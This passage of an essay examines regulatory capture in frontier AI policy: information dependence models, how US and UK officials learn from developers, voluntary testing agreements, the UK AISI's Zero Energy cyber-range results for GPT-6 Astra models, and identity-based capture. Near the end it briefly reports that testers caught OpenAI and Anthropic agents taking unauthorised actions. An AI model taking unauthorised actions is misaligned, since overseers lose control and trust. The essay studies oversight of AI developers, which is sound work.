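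With the example's numbers, the equations imply that about 49% of the banks a less able regulator leaves alone are bad, compared with 40% for an able one. Since half of all banks are bad, the less able regulator's review achieves almost nothing. This gets worse as banks become more sophisticated. When S reaches 0.94, a less able regulator understands none of their arguments.

Fear of a crisis does little to restrain these regulators. Able regulators also approve banks that later fail, so a failure is only weak evidence that the regulator lacks ability. By the same equations, a crisis lowers the estimated probability that the regulator is able from 50% to about 43%, while refusing an argument without an explanation lowers it to zero. This regulator therefore risks much less by approving a bad bank than by asking a basic question.

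The less able regulator knows that they learned nothing from the argument, so this is not cognitive capture in Buiter's sense. The two look the same from outside, but a private remark such as "I couldn't follow it" would support Hakenes and Schnabel's explanation over Buiter's.

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, also studies regulators who fear for their reputation. The paper argues from a model and from evidence on regulatory agencies that otherwise public-spirited officials may decide badly to keep interest groups quiet and mistakes out of sight. Hakenes and Schnabel offer no data, only numerical examples. Carpenter and Moss similarly find no empirical tests in the best-known books of formal theory in this field, including one by Laffont and Tirole, and think the models have limited application to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy.

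### When most of the knowledge is inside the firm

Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models an agency that can hardly build any expertise of its own. In the model, a legislature decides whether to give the agency power over a firm. The firm has most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants.

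McCarty's model also gives the agency a reason to avoid disagreeing with the firm. If their aims differ, the firm puts less into regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. An AI company might run fewer tests for dangerous capabilities if it expected each discovery to lead to a new restriction. A more independent agency could then have fewer test results to learn from.

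Moss and Carpenter caution that this analysis applies to one kind of complexity. In American drug regulation, they argue, the information that regulation produces outweighs the agency's disadvantage. Drug companies must run trials and submit the results before they can sell a product, so the regulator need not rely on what they volunteer. Frontier AI is at least as complex as pharmacology, but how much officials depend on developers will also vary with what the law requires developers to disclose.

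Too much information can have much the same effect as too little. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when interested parties swamp an agency with technical material. American agencies generally have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule and answer the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. A company with a large staff can therefore take up most of an agency's time, even if every document it submits is accurate. Consumer groups and academics, who cannot read or answer everything, tend to drop out.

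Regulators can also be outnumbered, which Hakenes and Schnabel leave out of their model. They quote the economist Gylfi Zoega, who described two lawyers from a regulator arriving at a bank to find 19 SUVs parked outside and 19 lawyers waiting for them.

### What approving uncheckable arguments does to the results

This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out the strategic behaviour in the models. Suppose there are 100 firms, half of them safe and half risky. If 80% of the safe firms and 20% of the risky ones can produce a case that officials understand, then 40 safe firms and 10 risky ones have such a case, while 10 safe firms and 40 risky ones do not. Suppose also that half of each group offers an argument that nobody in government can check, and that officials accept it.

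| What officials approve | Safe firms approved | Risky firms approved | Risky share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cases they understand | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Those cases and the uncheckable arguments | 45 | 30 | 40% |
| Every firm | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The risky share doubles because most firms without an understandable case are risky. Of the 25 extra approvals, 5 go to safe firms and 20 to risky ones. The lenient policy is worthwhile only if the benefit of approving one safe firm is more than four times the harm of approving one risky firm.

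The result also depends on safe and risky firms being equally likely to offer an uncheckable argument. If all 10 remaining safe firms offered one but only 2 of the 40 risky firms did, officials would approve 62 firms, of which just over 19% would be risky, slightly less than under the strict policy. So officials can reasonably accept an argument they cannot follow if risky firms would find it hard to produce one. But once firms learn that officials accept such arguments, every risky firm has a reason to prepare one, and the results move towards the bottom row.

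### When deferring to the firm is sensible

Officials who refuse all advice from industry will make avoidable mistakes. *Captured by financial institutions?* (Mosk, 2021) found that financial firms and their trade associations had substantial access to European Commission policymakers, and noted that such lobbying can provide useful expertise as well as lead to capture.

A simple calculation shows when an official who cares only about the public should defer. It is a textbook simplification, not McCarty's own model. Suppose that the official wants a policy to have an outcome of 0 on some scale, while the firm wants an outcome of b. The real outcome is the chosen policy plus an unknown factor x, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The official's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0. Acting alone, the official sets the policy at 0 and loses σ² on average.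 If the official lets the firm decide, and the firm knows x, the firm produces the outcome b and the official loses b². Deferring is therefore better whenever

b² < σ².

With b = 2 and σ = 3, the official loses 4 by deferring and 9 by acting alone. Deferring is therefore the official's best choice, even though it gives the firm exactly the outcome it wanted. If the government hires experts who reduce σ to 1, the loss from acting alone falls to 1, and deferring becomes a mistake.

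The firm may also be wrong. If the error in its estimate of x has mean zero and standard deviation τ, the expected loss from deferring is b² + τ². The firm's advice is then worth following only if its interests are close enough to the public's and it knows substantially more than the government.

Officials usually ask for advice without handing over the decision, which gives the firm a reason to exaggerate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses this problem when exaggerating carries no direct penalty and the listener cannot verify the advice. In its standard example, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants a decision that matches the truth, while the adviser wants one that is higher by b. If b is less than a quarter, the adviser can credibly convey something, though only in broad categories such as "low"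 or "high". If b is a quarter or more, a sensible listener ignores the advice because none of it is credible. Advice can be more informative if officials can verify it later and punish false claims.

Removing industry's influence altogether may also reduce what officials learn. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models capture as a change in an official's preferences brought about by industry's effort. Some of that effort only wins the official over, but some also produces useful information about policy. In this model, the chance of winning the official over can give industry a reason to produce more of that information.

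### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

Laffont and Tirole assume a monopoly or a cohesive industry, and Hakenes and Schnabel assume a single bank. AI developers compete and disagree about some regulations, so one developer may have the skill and the motive to expose another's bad argument. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that such rivalry can protect even an unsophisticated decision-maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Models that assume a single firm or a cohesive industry therefore fit best on questions where AI developers agree, because no developer has much reason to expose a claim that helps all of them, such as an exaggerated estimate of what a testing requirement would cost.

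The regulators in these models also have no one else to ask. In practice, officials can consult academics, independent testers and their own governments' testing institutes, though how much they learn from each is a separate question. Access to outside experts would reduce σ in the calculation above. It would also help Hakenes and Schnabel's less able regulator, who could have an argument checked discreetly. It would help less if the experts needed the developer's permission to examine the AI model.

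The banks in Hakenes and Schnabel's model know whether they are good or bad. AI developers, however, often do not know everything their systems can do, and may sincerely give assurances that turn out to be false. In such cases, paying officials to reveal what they know, as Congress does in Laffont and Tirole's model, would not help, because neither the developers nor the officials are hiding anything.

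The fear of looking incompetent may also be weaker in AI policy, where even leading researchers disagree and an official can admit uncertainty without much embarrassment. It is probably stronger for staff hired by a testing institute for their technical expertise. The fear of blame could even make an official too cautious, if the public would remember who approved a model that later caused a disaster.

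Hakenes and Schnabel focus on a regulator who will tighten the rules unless the bank argues successfully against it. If the regulator is already inclined to leave the bank alone, the bank stays unregulated without having to argue. Much of AI policy starts from that position, since developers face no new rules unless the government acts. In those cases, advocates of regulation have to persuade officials, and they may need information that only the developers have.

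## How US and UK officials learn about frontier AI

US and UK officials learn about frontier AI from technical advisers, training courses, written submissions, meetings with developers, and government-run tests. Developers contribute to nearly all of these sources but control some far more than others. A senator at a private meeting hears what the company chooses to say, while a government tester with access to the model may find something the company did not know.

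### An early picture from interviews

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best early account of these channels. Kevin Wei held 17 anonymous online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and five were with academics and other researchers. Six were with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three with people at European Union think tanks and one with an expert at a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

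Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, asked what was missing, and asked which mattered most for AI at the time. The main counts were these:

| Channel | Interviews naming it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
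| Information management: choosing what to disclose | 9 |
| Status: benefiting from technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |

Information management is the closest of these to information dependence. Interviewees pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies disclosed little about their training data. Some companies also said they did not know how their data suppliers treated workers. A former congressional staffer described a hearing with representatives of a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials with experience in preventing cybercrime. The representatives mixed useful information with points that suited the company, and a listener without the same expertise would struggle to separate the two.

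Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues also warned against concluding that capture had already happened. Most who described what capture might look like feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. Together, the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no shared standard of the public interest for judging policy.

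The counts measure the opinions of a small group at an early stage, before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Because Wei supplied the list, a channel could get a high count simply by being easy to recognise. Only two interviewees were listed under government, both from Congress, so the study has little evidence on how agencies or ministers learn. Still, most of the sample did not think that industry had captured policy, though that view would not be surprising in a group drawn largely from advocacy groups and universities.

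### The Senate's closed forums

The Senate had finished its own attempt to learn about AI a few weeks before those interviews. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums, at which invited guests briefed senators in private. The first, on 13 September, had just over twenty guests, including the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, union leaders, civil rights advocates and Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to a format that kept out the press and the public.

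The senators chose the guests, but developers decided what to disclose. The forums were not hearings, and guests did not have to testify under oath or produce documents. If a developer had exaggerated a model's abilities or not mentioned a failed safety test, no one would have corrected it unless another guest knew better.

One of Wei's interviewees connected the guest list to hiring. Schumer's top aide had become a public policy executive at Microsoft, the only company with two representatives at the first forum. Connections may explain the second seat, but the count may also include Bill Gates, who attended along with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Gates co-founded the company but had left its board in 2020, and the Senate might well have invited him anyway.

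Later forums covered subjects such as elections, copyright and national security, and more than 150 people took part in the series. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left most of the legislation to Senate committees. Several advocacy groups complained that the roadmap made little use of what critics of the industry had told the senators. The senators had heard both sides, so the complaint was about how they weighed the evidence.

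### Advisers and training with outside funding

Wei's interviewees said that companies can help pay for technical posts that government cannot fund itself. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, recruited a small group of AI fellows with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed other fellows, mainly with money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Most of Open Philanthropy's funding came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic.

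These funders wanted different things from Congress. Open Philanthropy was known for its concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics of Horizon feared that its fellows would shift attention from present harms to licensing rules that might suit the largest developers. The worry about company money was more familiar, that fellows would go easy on their sponsors.

A company that pays for a fellow can stop paying, but it cannot control what the fellow reads or whom they call, so its influence is likely to be subtler than direct control. One interviewee told Wei that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made them less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. This could reflect bias towards the sponsors, but it could equally mean that the fellows had spotted unworkable proposals. Wei and colleagues note that companies themselves may want rules that work,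 because bad rules harm their business.

Company training reaches far more officials, though it mostly teaches them to use products. In July 2025 the UK government announced that Google would help train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030. A month later, the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, agreed a price of $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The deal included training, and the introductory year was due to end in August 2026. Anthropic matched the price, and Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency.

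A company that writes a course can leave out its product's weaknesses. But civil servants who use a chatbot every day will find many of its mistakes. Few of them work on AI policy. The low prices also have a commercial purpose, since an agency that has built its work around a product may later pay full price for it. Any effect on regulation is speculative. At most, the training makes officials familiar with one company's products and vocabulary, and they learn almost nothing from it about whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

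### What companies put in writing

US agencies also ask the public for written evidence before they issue rules or guidance. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs in AI policy of "information capture", Wendy Wagner's term for swamping agencies with technical material. It uses 40 federal dockets (proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. Each was closely related to AI and had led to a published government response.

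The dockets received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed attachments shorter than two pages, near-identical comments from mass campaigns, and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. The model's F1 scores, which combine the share of citations it found with the share of its extractions that were correct, ranged from 0.81 to 0.86.

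Businesses were the largest group of commenters, with 709 comments. The table compares the number of citations in comments of the same length.

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, whose comments relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than their members did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two may divide the work, with firms making informal arguments and their associations supplying the formal references.

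The researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so more than others, as an earlier study had found in public health. Self-citation was common among all types but concentrated in a few organisations, with 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis accounting for 55% of it. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society organisations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as something to study further.

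Companies' comments contained less technical literature than other commenters' did, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were swamping agencies with it. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

This is good evidence against one form of influence. It is weaker evidence against dependence, because officials can look up a citation. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results without citing anything would score low on this measure, even though an agency could not check its claims. The study also leaves out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, and its "business" category covers every kind of company, with no separate figures for developers. It does not measure whether agencies acted on the comments, but it cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about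 two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Agreements without a right of access

Officials cannot examine a model through briefings or comments, so both governments have made agreements with developers. The UK signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. The memoranda combine plans to use AI in public services or science with promises to work with UK AISI, the government's testing institute. They are statements of intent with no legal force, so a developer can withhold a model without breaking the law.

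The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its voluntary security work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. The second purpose gives developers a reason to cooperate, because they get free expert help in finding flaws. It also resembles the habit of solving problems together with the firm, which Adair Turner worried about in banking supervision.

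Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the arrangement works. UK AISI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 before release, and in January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access to their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. A member of Parliament who wanted to know which companies had withheld access had to rely on what the companies or the press disclosed.

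On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had renegotiated these to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) says that every major American frontier developer was taking part.

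These agreements are also voluntary, but the US government can give American developers stronger reasons to comply than Britain can through law or diplomacy. In June 2026 it temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which showed that it can restrict a company's sales. An executive order from around the same time provides for the US government to see certain models before other trusted partners do. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system de facto licensing.

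In August 2026, the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed basic facts that were unclear, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. American officials may therefore know a good deal about new models without Congress or the public being able to assess what they know.

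CAISI's independence from the White House is also in doubt. According to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November (*AP sources*, 2026), its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Political control of this kind is different from capture by developers, and could make the centre tougher on them. But it gives officials elsewhere in government another reason to wonder whether they are seeing complete test results.

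### Who kept models from the British testers

Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, which showed how fragile the institute's access was. According to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this had never happened before with a major model, and comparable American organisations had received access. Anthropic, which had signed its memorandum with the UK government 19 months before the release, did not publicly explain its decision.

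A government can at least test the public version of a model once it is on general sale. Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved partners in an industry group that Anthropic had formed, so the institute could not simply buy access.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This time the explanation was clearer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from British testers until US authorities had examined them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it might also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, and UK officials saw Anthropic's decision as falling into line with the Trump administration.

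On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI would continue to test the most powerful models before release. He was "very confident" about access to the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought Britain could not sensibly base its strategy on UK AISI for more than another two years, because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. A British law requiring such tests would help with Newton-Rex's concern but less with McBride's,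 since an American company might then have to choose between a British legal duty and a request from its own government.

The best-documented refusal matters to the question of capture because it came at a government's request. The UK depended on developers for access, but in this case the developers were apparently following American policy. A critic who knew only that British officials lacked information might wrongly blame the companies' own strategy.

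### What the Zero Energy test added

A month after access resumed, UK AISI ran the test that best shows what a government can find out for itself. The test uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute had deliberately left a way into that network. It then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

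The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

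The two Astra models went beyond known methods by forming and testing hypotheses about the network and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this before in its ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

Some features made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that nobody was monitoring the network and responding to intruders, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer ways in but less to search. The institute still considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

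The government gained much of this knowledge independently of the developer. It chose the question, built the network with help from another firm, and observed the results itself. It learned something that contradicted its own forecast. Officials no longer have to rely on OpenAI to tell them whether a frontier model can attack a hardened network.

UK AISI said its results supported OpenAI's own assessment. The company's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 17 November, had already placed the model in "Critical", its top category of cyber risk. This agreement does not indicate deference, because the models could have failed the tests. But confirming a company's warning takes less independence than contradicting its reassurance. The institute has also reported some unwelcome findings. In August 2026 its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the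 laboratory, and OpenAI continued to supply models afterwards.

OpenAI still controlled what UK AISI could test. The institute examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which nobody could have done with the public product. This was the right version for measuring what the model can do, but testing it could not show how well the safeguards work. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity requests. Officials would need a different test to check that claim, which matters more to the company's customers.

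The institute also had limited time. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, at most 96 hours. At the median speeds, that is enough for six successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra one after another, or two of GPT-6 Astra. Testers can run several copies at once, but a model that needed 100 hours to break in would still have failed every attempt and looked safer than it was. In July UK AISI warned that tests with small computing budgets can also understate cyber risks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

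Voluntary access could also distort the overall record, even if every test is conducted honestly. If developers submitted only the models they expected to do well, officials would see only reassuring results. In November, however, OpenAI handed over a model that it had itself rated as critically dangerous, which is evidence against such selection. It is unknown whether other developers would do the same on this range. UK AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and says it expects to test other companies' models in future.

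## When officials identify with the industry

When officials cannot test a developer's claim themselves, they must decide how much to trust the company's people. Kwak predicts that regulators will adopt a position more readily when they see the person advancing it as a member of their own group.

### Why belonging affects judgement

According to social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s, people base part of their sense of who they are on the groups they belong to. Everyone belongs to several groups, and the one most prominent in a given situation has the most influence on what they think and do. A bank supervisor might be a civil servant, an economist and a former banker, and might feel more like one or another depending on who else is in the room.

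Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers sort strangers into groups at random or by a trivial criterion. In one that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more often and punished them less. A study of the Swiss army found a similar effect in groups that lived and worked together. Officers on a joint training programme trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other officers, and were more trustworthy towards them. The officers were assigned to platoons at random, so earlier friendships or shared opinions cannot explain the difference.

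These experiments show that group membership alone can change whom people trust. They are weaker evidence of how much it would change a regulator's decision, because a regulator has legal duties, has colleagues who read the file, and knows far more about the other side than which group they belong to.

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton built the same idea into a theory of individual choice, in which people get satisfaction from an identity itself. How much they get depends on the group's social status, how closely they resemble its ideal member, and how well their own and other people's conduct matches what they expect of the group. Behaving as they think a member should can therefore be rewarding even when they gain nothing else from it.

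A simple version, which is not Akerlof and Kranton's own model, shows what this could do to policy. Suppose an official thinks a testing rule would do good worth V, but supporting it would feel out of character, at a personal cost of d. The official supports the rule only if

V > d.

If the identity cost d is 2, the official supports a rule worth 5 and opposes one worth 1. Without that cost, the official would support both, since both do some good. Identity changes only the close decisions in this example, which fits Kwak's view that social influence often decides the choice between defensible policies.

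Kwak thinks identity can affect regulators in two ways. They may feel closer to one side in a dispute, such as bankers or consumers, and so trust its information more. They may also be influenced by how they see their own job. The argument that looser rules on late fees make credit cheaper will appeal more to an official who sees themselves as a steward of efficient markets than to one who sees themselves as a defender of ordinary people against big companies, even if both want borrowers to be better off.

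### The examiner in the bank

According to Kwak, members of the team setting up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive who had flown in from another office introduced himself to someone he mistook for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they came from the bank's existing regulator. Such regulators keep examiners on site at the largest institutions, and Kwak takes the remark as a sign that this examiner felt closer to the bank than to the visitors from Washington.

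The examiner may have meant only that they worked in the same building. Even if Kwak is right about the remark, he does not link it to any lenient decision.

Kwak argues more broadly that people rarely became bank regulators in order to protect consumers, because before 2010 no federal agency had consumer protection in banking as its main task. Many officials also went on to represent the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which probably attracts people who already have strong views about protecting the environment. But he notes an objection from the legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, who think agency staff care less about ideology than about their careers, the quality of their work and professional standards.

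### A survey of Dutch supervisors

The most direct test of the idea is Veltrop and de Haan's *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014). The two researchers, who both worked at the Dutch central bank, sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone responsible for financial supervision there and at the Netherlands' financial conduct authority. Their analysis covers 254 supervisors, who had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial industry before joining.

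Six items measured identification with the industry on a scale from 1 to 7. Supervisors said, for example, whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult, and whether they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. Four more items measured how strongly they identified with being a supervisor. To measure job performance, Veltrop and de Haan asked supervisors how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties".

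| Relationship | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Years in the industry and identification with it | 0.18 |
| Identification with the industry and job performance | −0.17 |
| Change in the second relationship as professional identification rises | +0.17 |

Standardised coefficients are measured in standard deviations. The first row means that supervisors with about 6.4 more years in the industry scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on identification with it. The second means that supervisors who identified more with the industry rated their own performance lower.

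The third row says that this second relationship was weaker among people who identified strongly with being a supervisor. In the model that includes this effect, the slope is

−0.20 + 0.17p,

where p is how far a person's professional identification lies above or below the average, in standard deviations. For someone one standard deviation below average the slope is −0.37. For someone one standard deviation above, it is −0.03, which is practically zero.

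All these effects are small. Multiplying the first two coefficients gives −0.03, the estimated effect of industry experience on performance through identification. In raw terms, 6.4 extra years in the industry go with a performance score about 0.02 points lower, against an average of 6.06. Supervisors also did not identify much with the industry on average, scoring 3.2 on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

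The second finding also depends on what the analysis holds constant. By itself, identification with the industry had almost no correlation with performance (−0.05). But people who identified with the industry also tended to identify with their profession (a correlation of 0.40), and professional identification went with better performance (0.22). Holding professional identification constant, these three correlations imply a coefficient of

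(−0.05 − 0.40 × 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.40²) ≈ −0.16,

which is nearly the whole reported effect. The adjustment is reasonable, because some people feel attached to every group they belong to. But it means that supervisors who identified with banks did not, on the whole, rate themselves noticeably worse.

Veltrop and de Haan surveyed everyone only once, so they cannot show whether identification or poor performance came first. Supervisors who felt they were doing badly may have started to think of themselves as bankers again. Respondents also rated their own identification and performance on the same form, which can create false relationships between answers. Veltrop and de Haan reply that this bias cannot produce the kind of effect in the third row. That is a good defence of the third finding but not of the second.

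The performance measure is a bigger problem for studying capture. A supervisor can complete every assigned duty and still be lenient with banks, and a boss who sympathised with the banks might rate that supervisor highly. Veltrop and de Haan interpret their results as evidence of leniency, but they did not examine any supervisory decisions.

They also conclude that time spent as a supervisor does not affect identification with the industry, but their own regression suggests it does. Longer-serving supervisors identified with the industry slightly more (coefficient 0.14, significant at the 5% level), as Buiter's idea of osmosis would predict.

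### A different result from nursing homes

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) found that tougher Australian nursing home inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. If the same happened in the Netherlands, the longest-serving supervisors would look more sympathetic to banks even if nobody had changed their mind.

Makkai and Braithwaite distinguished three attitudes among inspectors: identification with the industry, sympathy with the problems firms face in meeting standards, and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. But past jobs did not predict identification or sympathy. The inspectors who scored high on these were the ones who hoped to get a job in the industry later.

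This may be compatible with the Dutch finding about past experience, although the two seem to contradict each other. Former bankers may be more likely than other supervisors to want to return to banking, and Veltrop and de Haan did not include career hopes in their analysis. If career hopes drive identification, then it is partly a product of self-interest, and cultural capture becomes hard to distinguish from material capture.

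The Australian study also found that neither inspectors' attitudes nor their career paths explained much about how tough they were in practice. This is a serious problem for the theory, because if it holds in other fields, a government could employ many people who identify with an industry and still enforce its rules as strictly as before.

### Investors in the White House

None of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry. The interviewees thought group identity had limited influence, mostly through party loyalty, as when lobbyists appealed to officials of their own party. This is only weak evidence that identification was absent. Few of the interviewees worked in government, and an official who has come to think like a developer may not notice the change or mention it to a researcher.

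The Trump administration, which took office a year later, gave senior AI posts to people from technology investing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's AI and crypto "czar". Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser and helped shape the administration's AI Action Plan. Vice President JD Vance had also worked in venture capital.

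Vance has described his own loyalties in public. In March 2025 he spoke at a summit organised by Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism*. A journalist had written about tension between "techno-optimists" and the populist right, and Vance called himself "a proud member of both tribes". In the White House transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (Vance, 2025), he also calls himself a huge fan of the audience and says that it is time to align the interests of technology firms with those of the country.

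Senior politicians rarely say anything that close to an answer on a social identity questionnaire. But the speech also contains evidence against Vance's identifying with the industry. He mostly called the technologists "you guys" or "they", and kept "we" for the administration and the country. He recalled a Silicon Valley dinner from his "tech days" at which he worried aloud that people who lost their jobs would lose their sense of purpose. The head of a multibillion-dollar company suggested that immersive video games would replace it, and Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave because these people were crazy. He told his audience that most of them were probably different. A politician speaking to investors has reason to flatter them, so neither the praise nor the joke is strong evidence of what he feels.

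Sacks and Krishnan came from the industry, so any identification with it probably began before they took office. The president chose people who already held these views, so nobody in government had to be persuaded. Both had also been investors, who back many competing start-ups and do not always want what the largest developers want. In October 2025 Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

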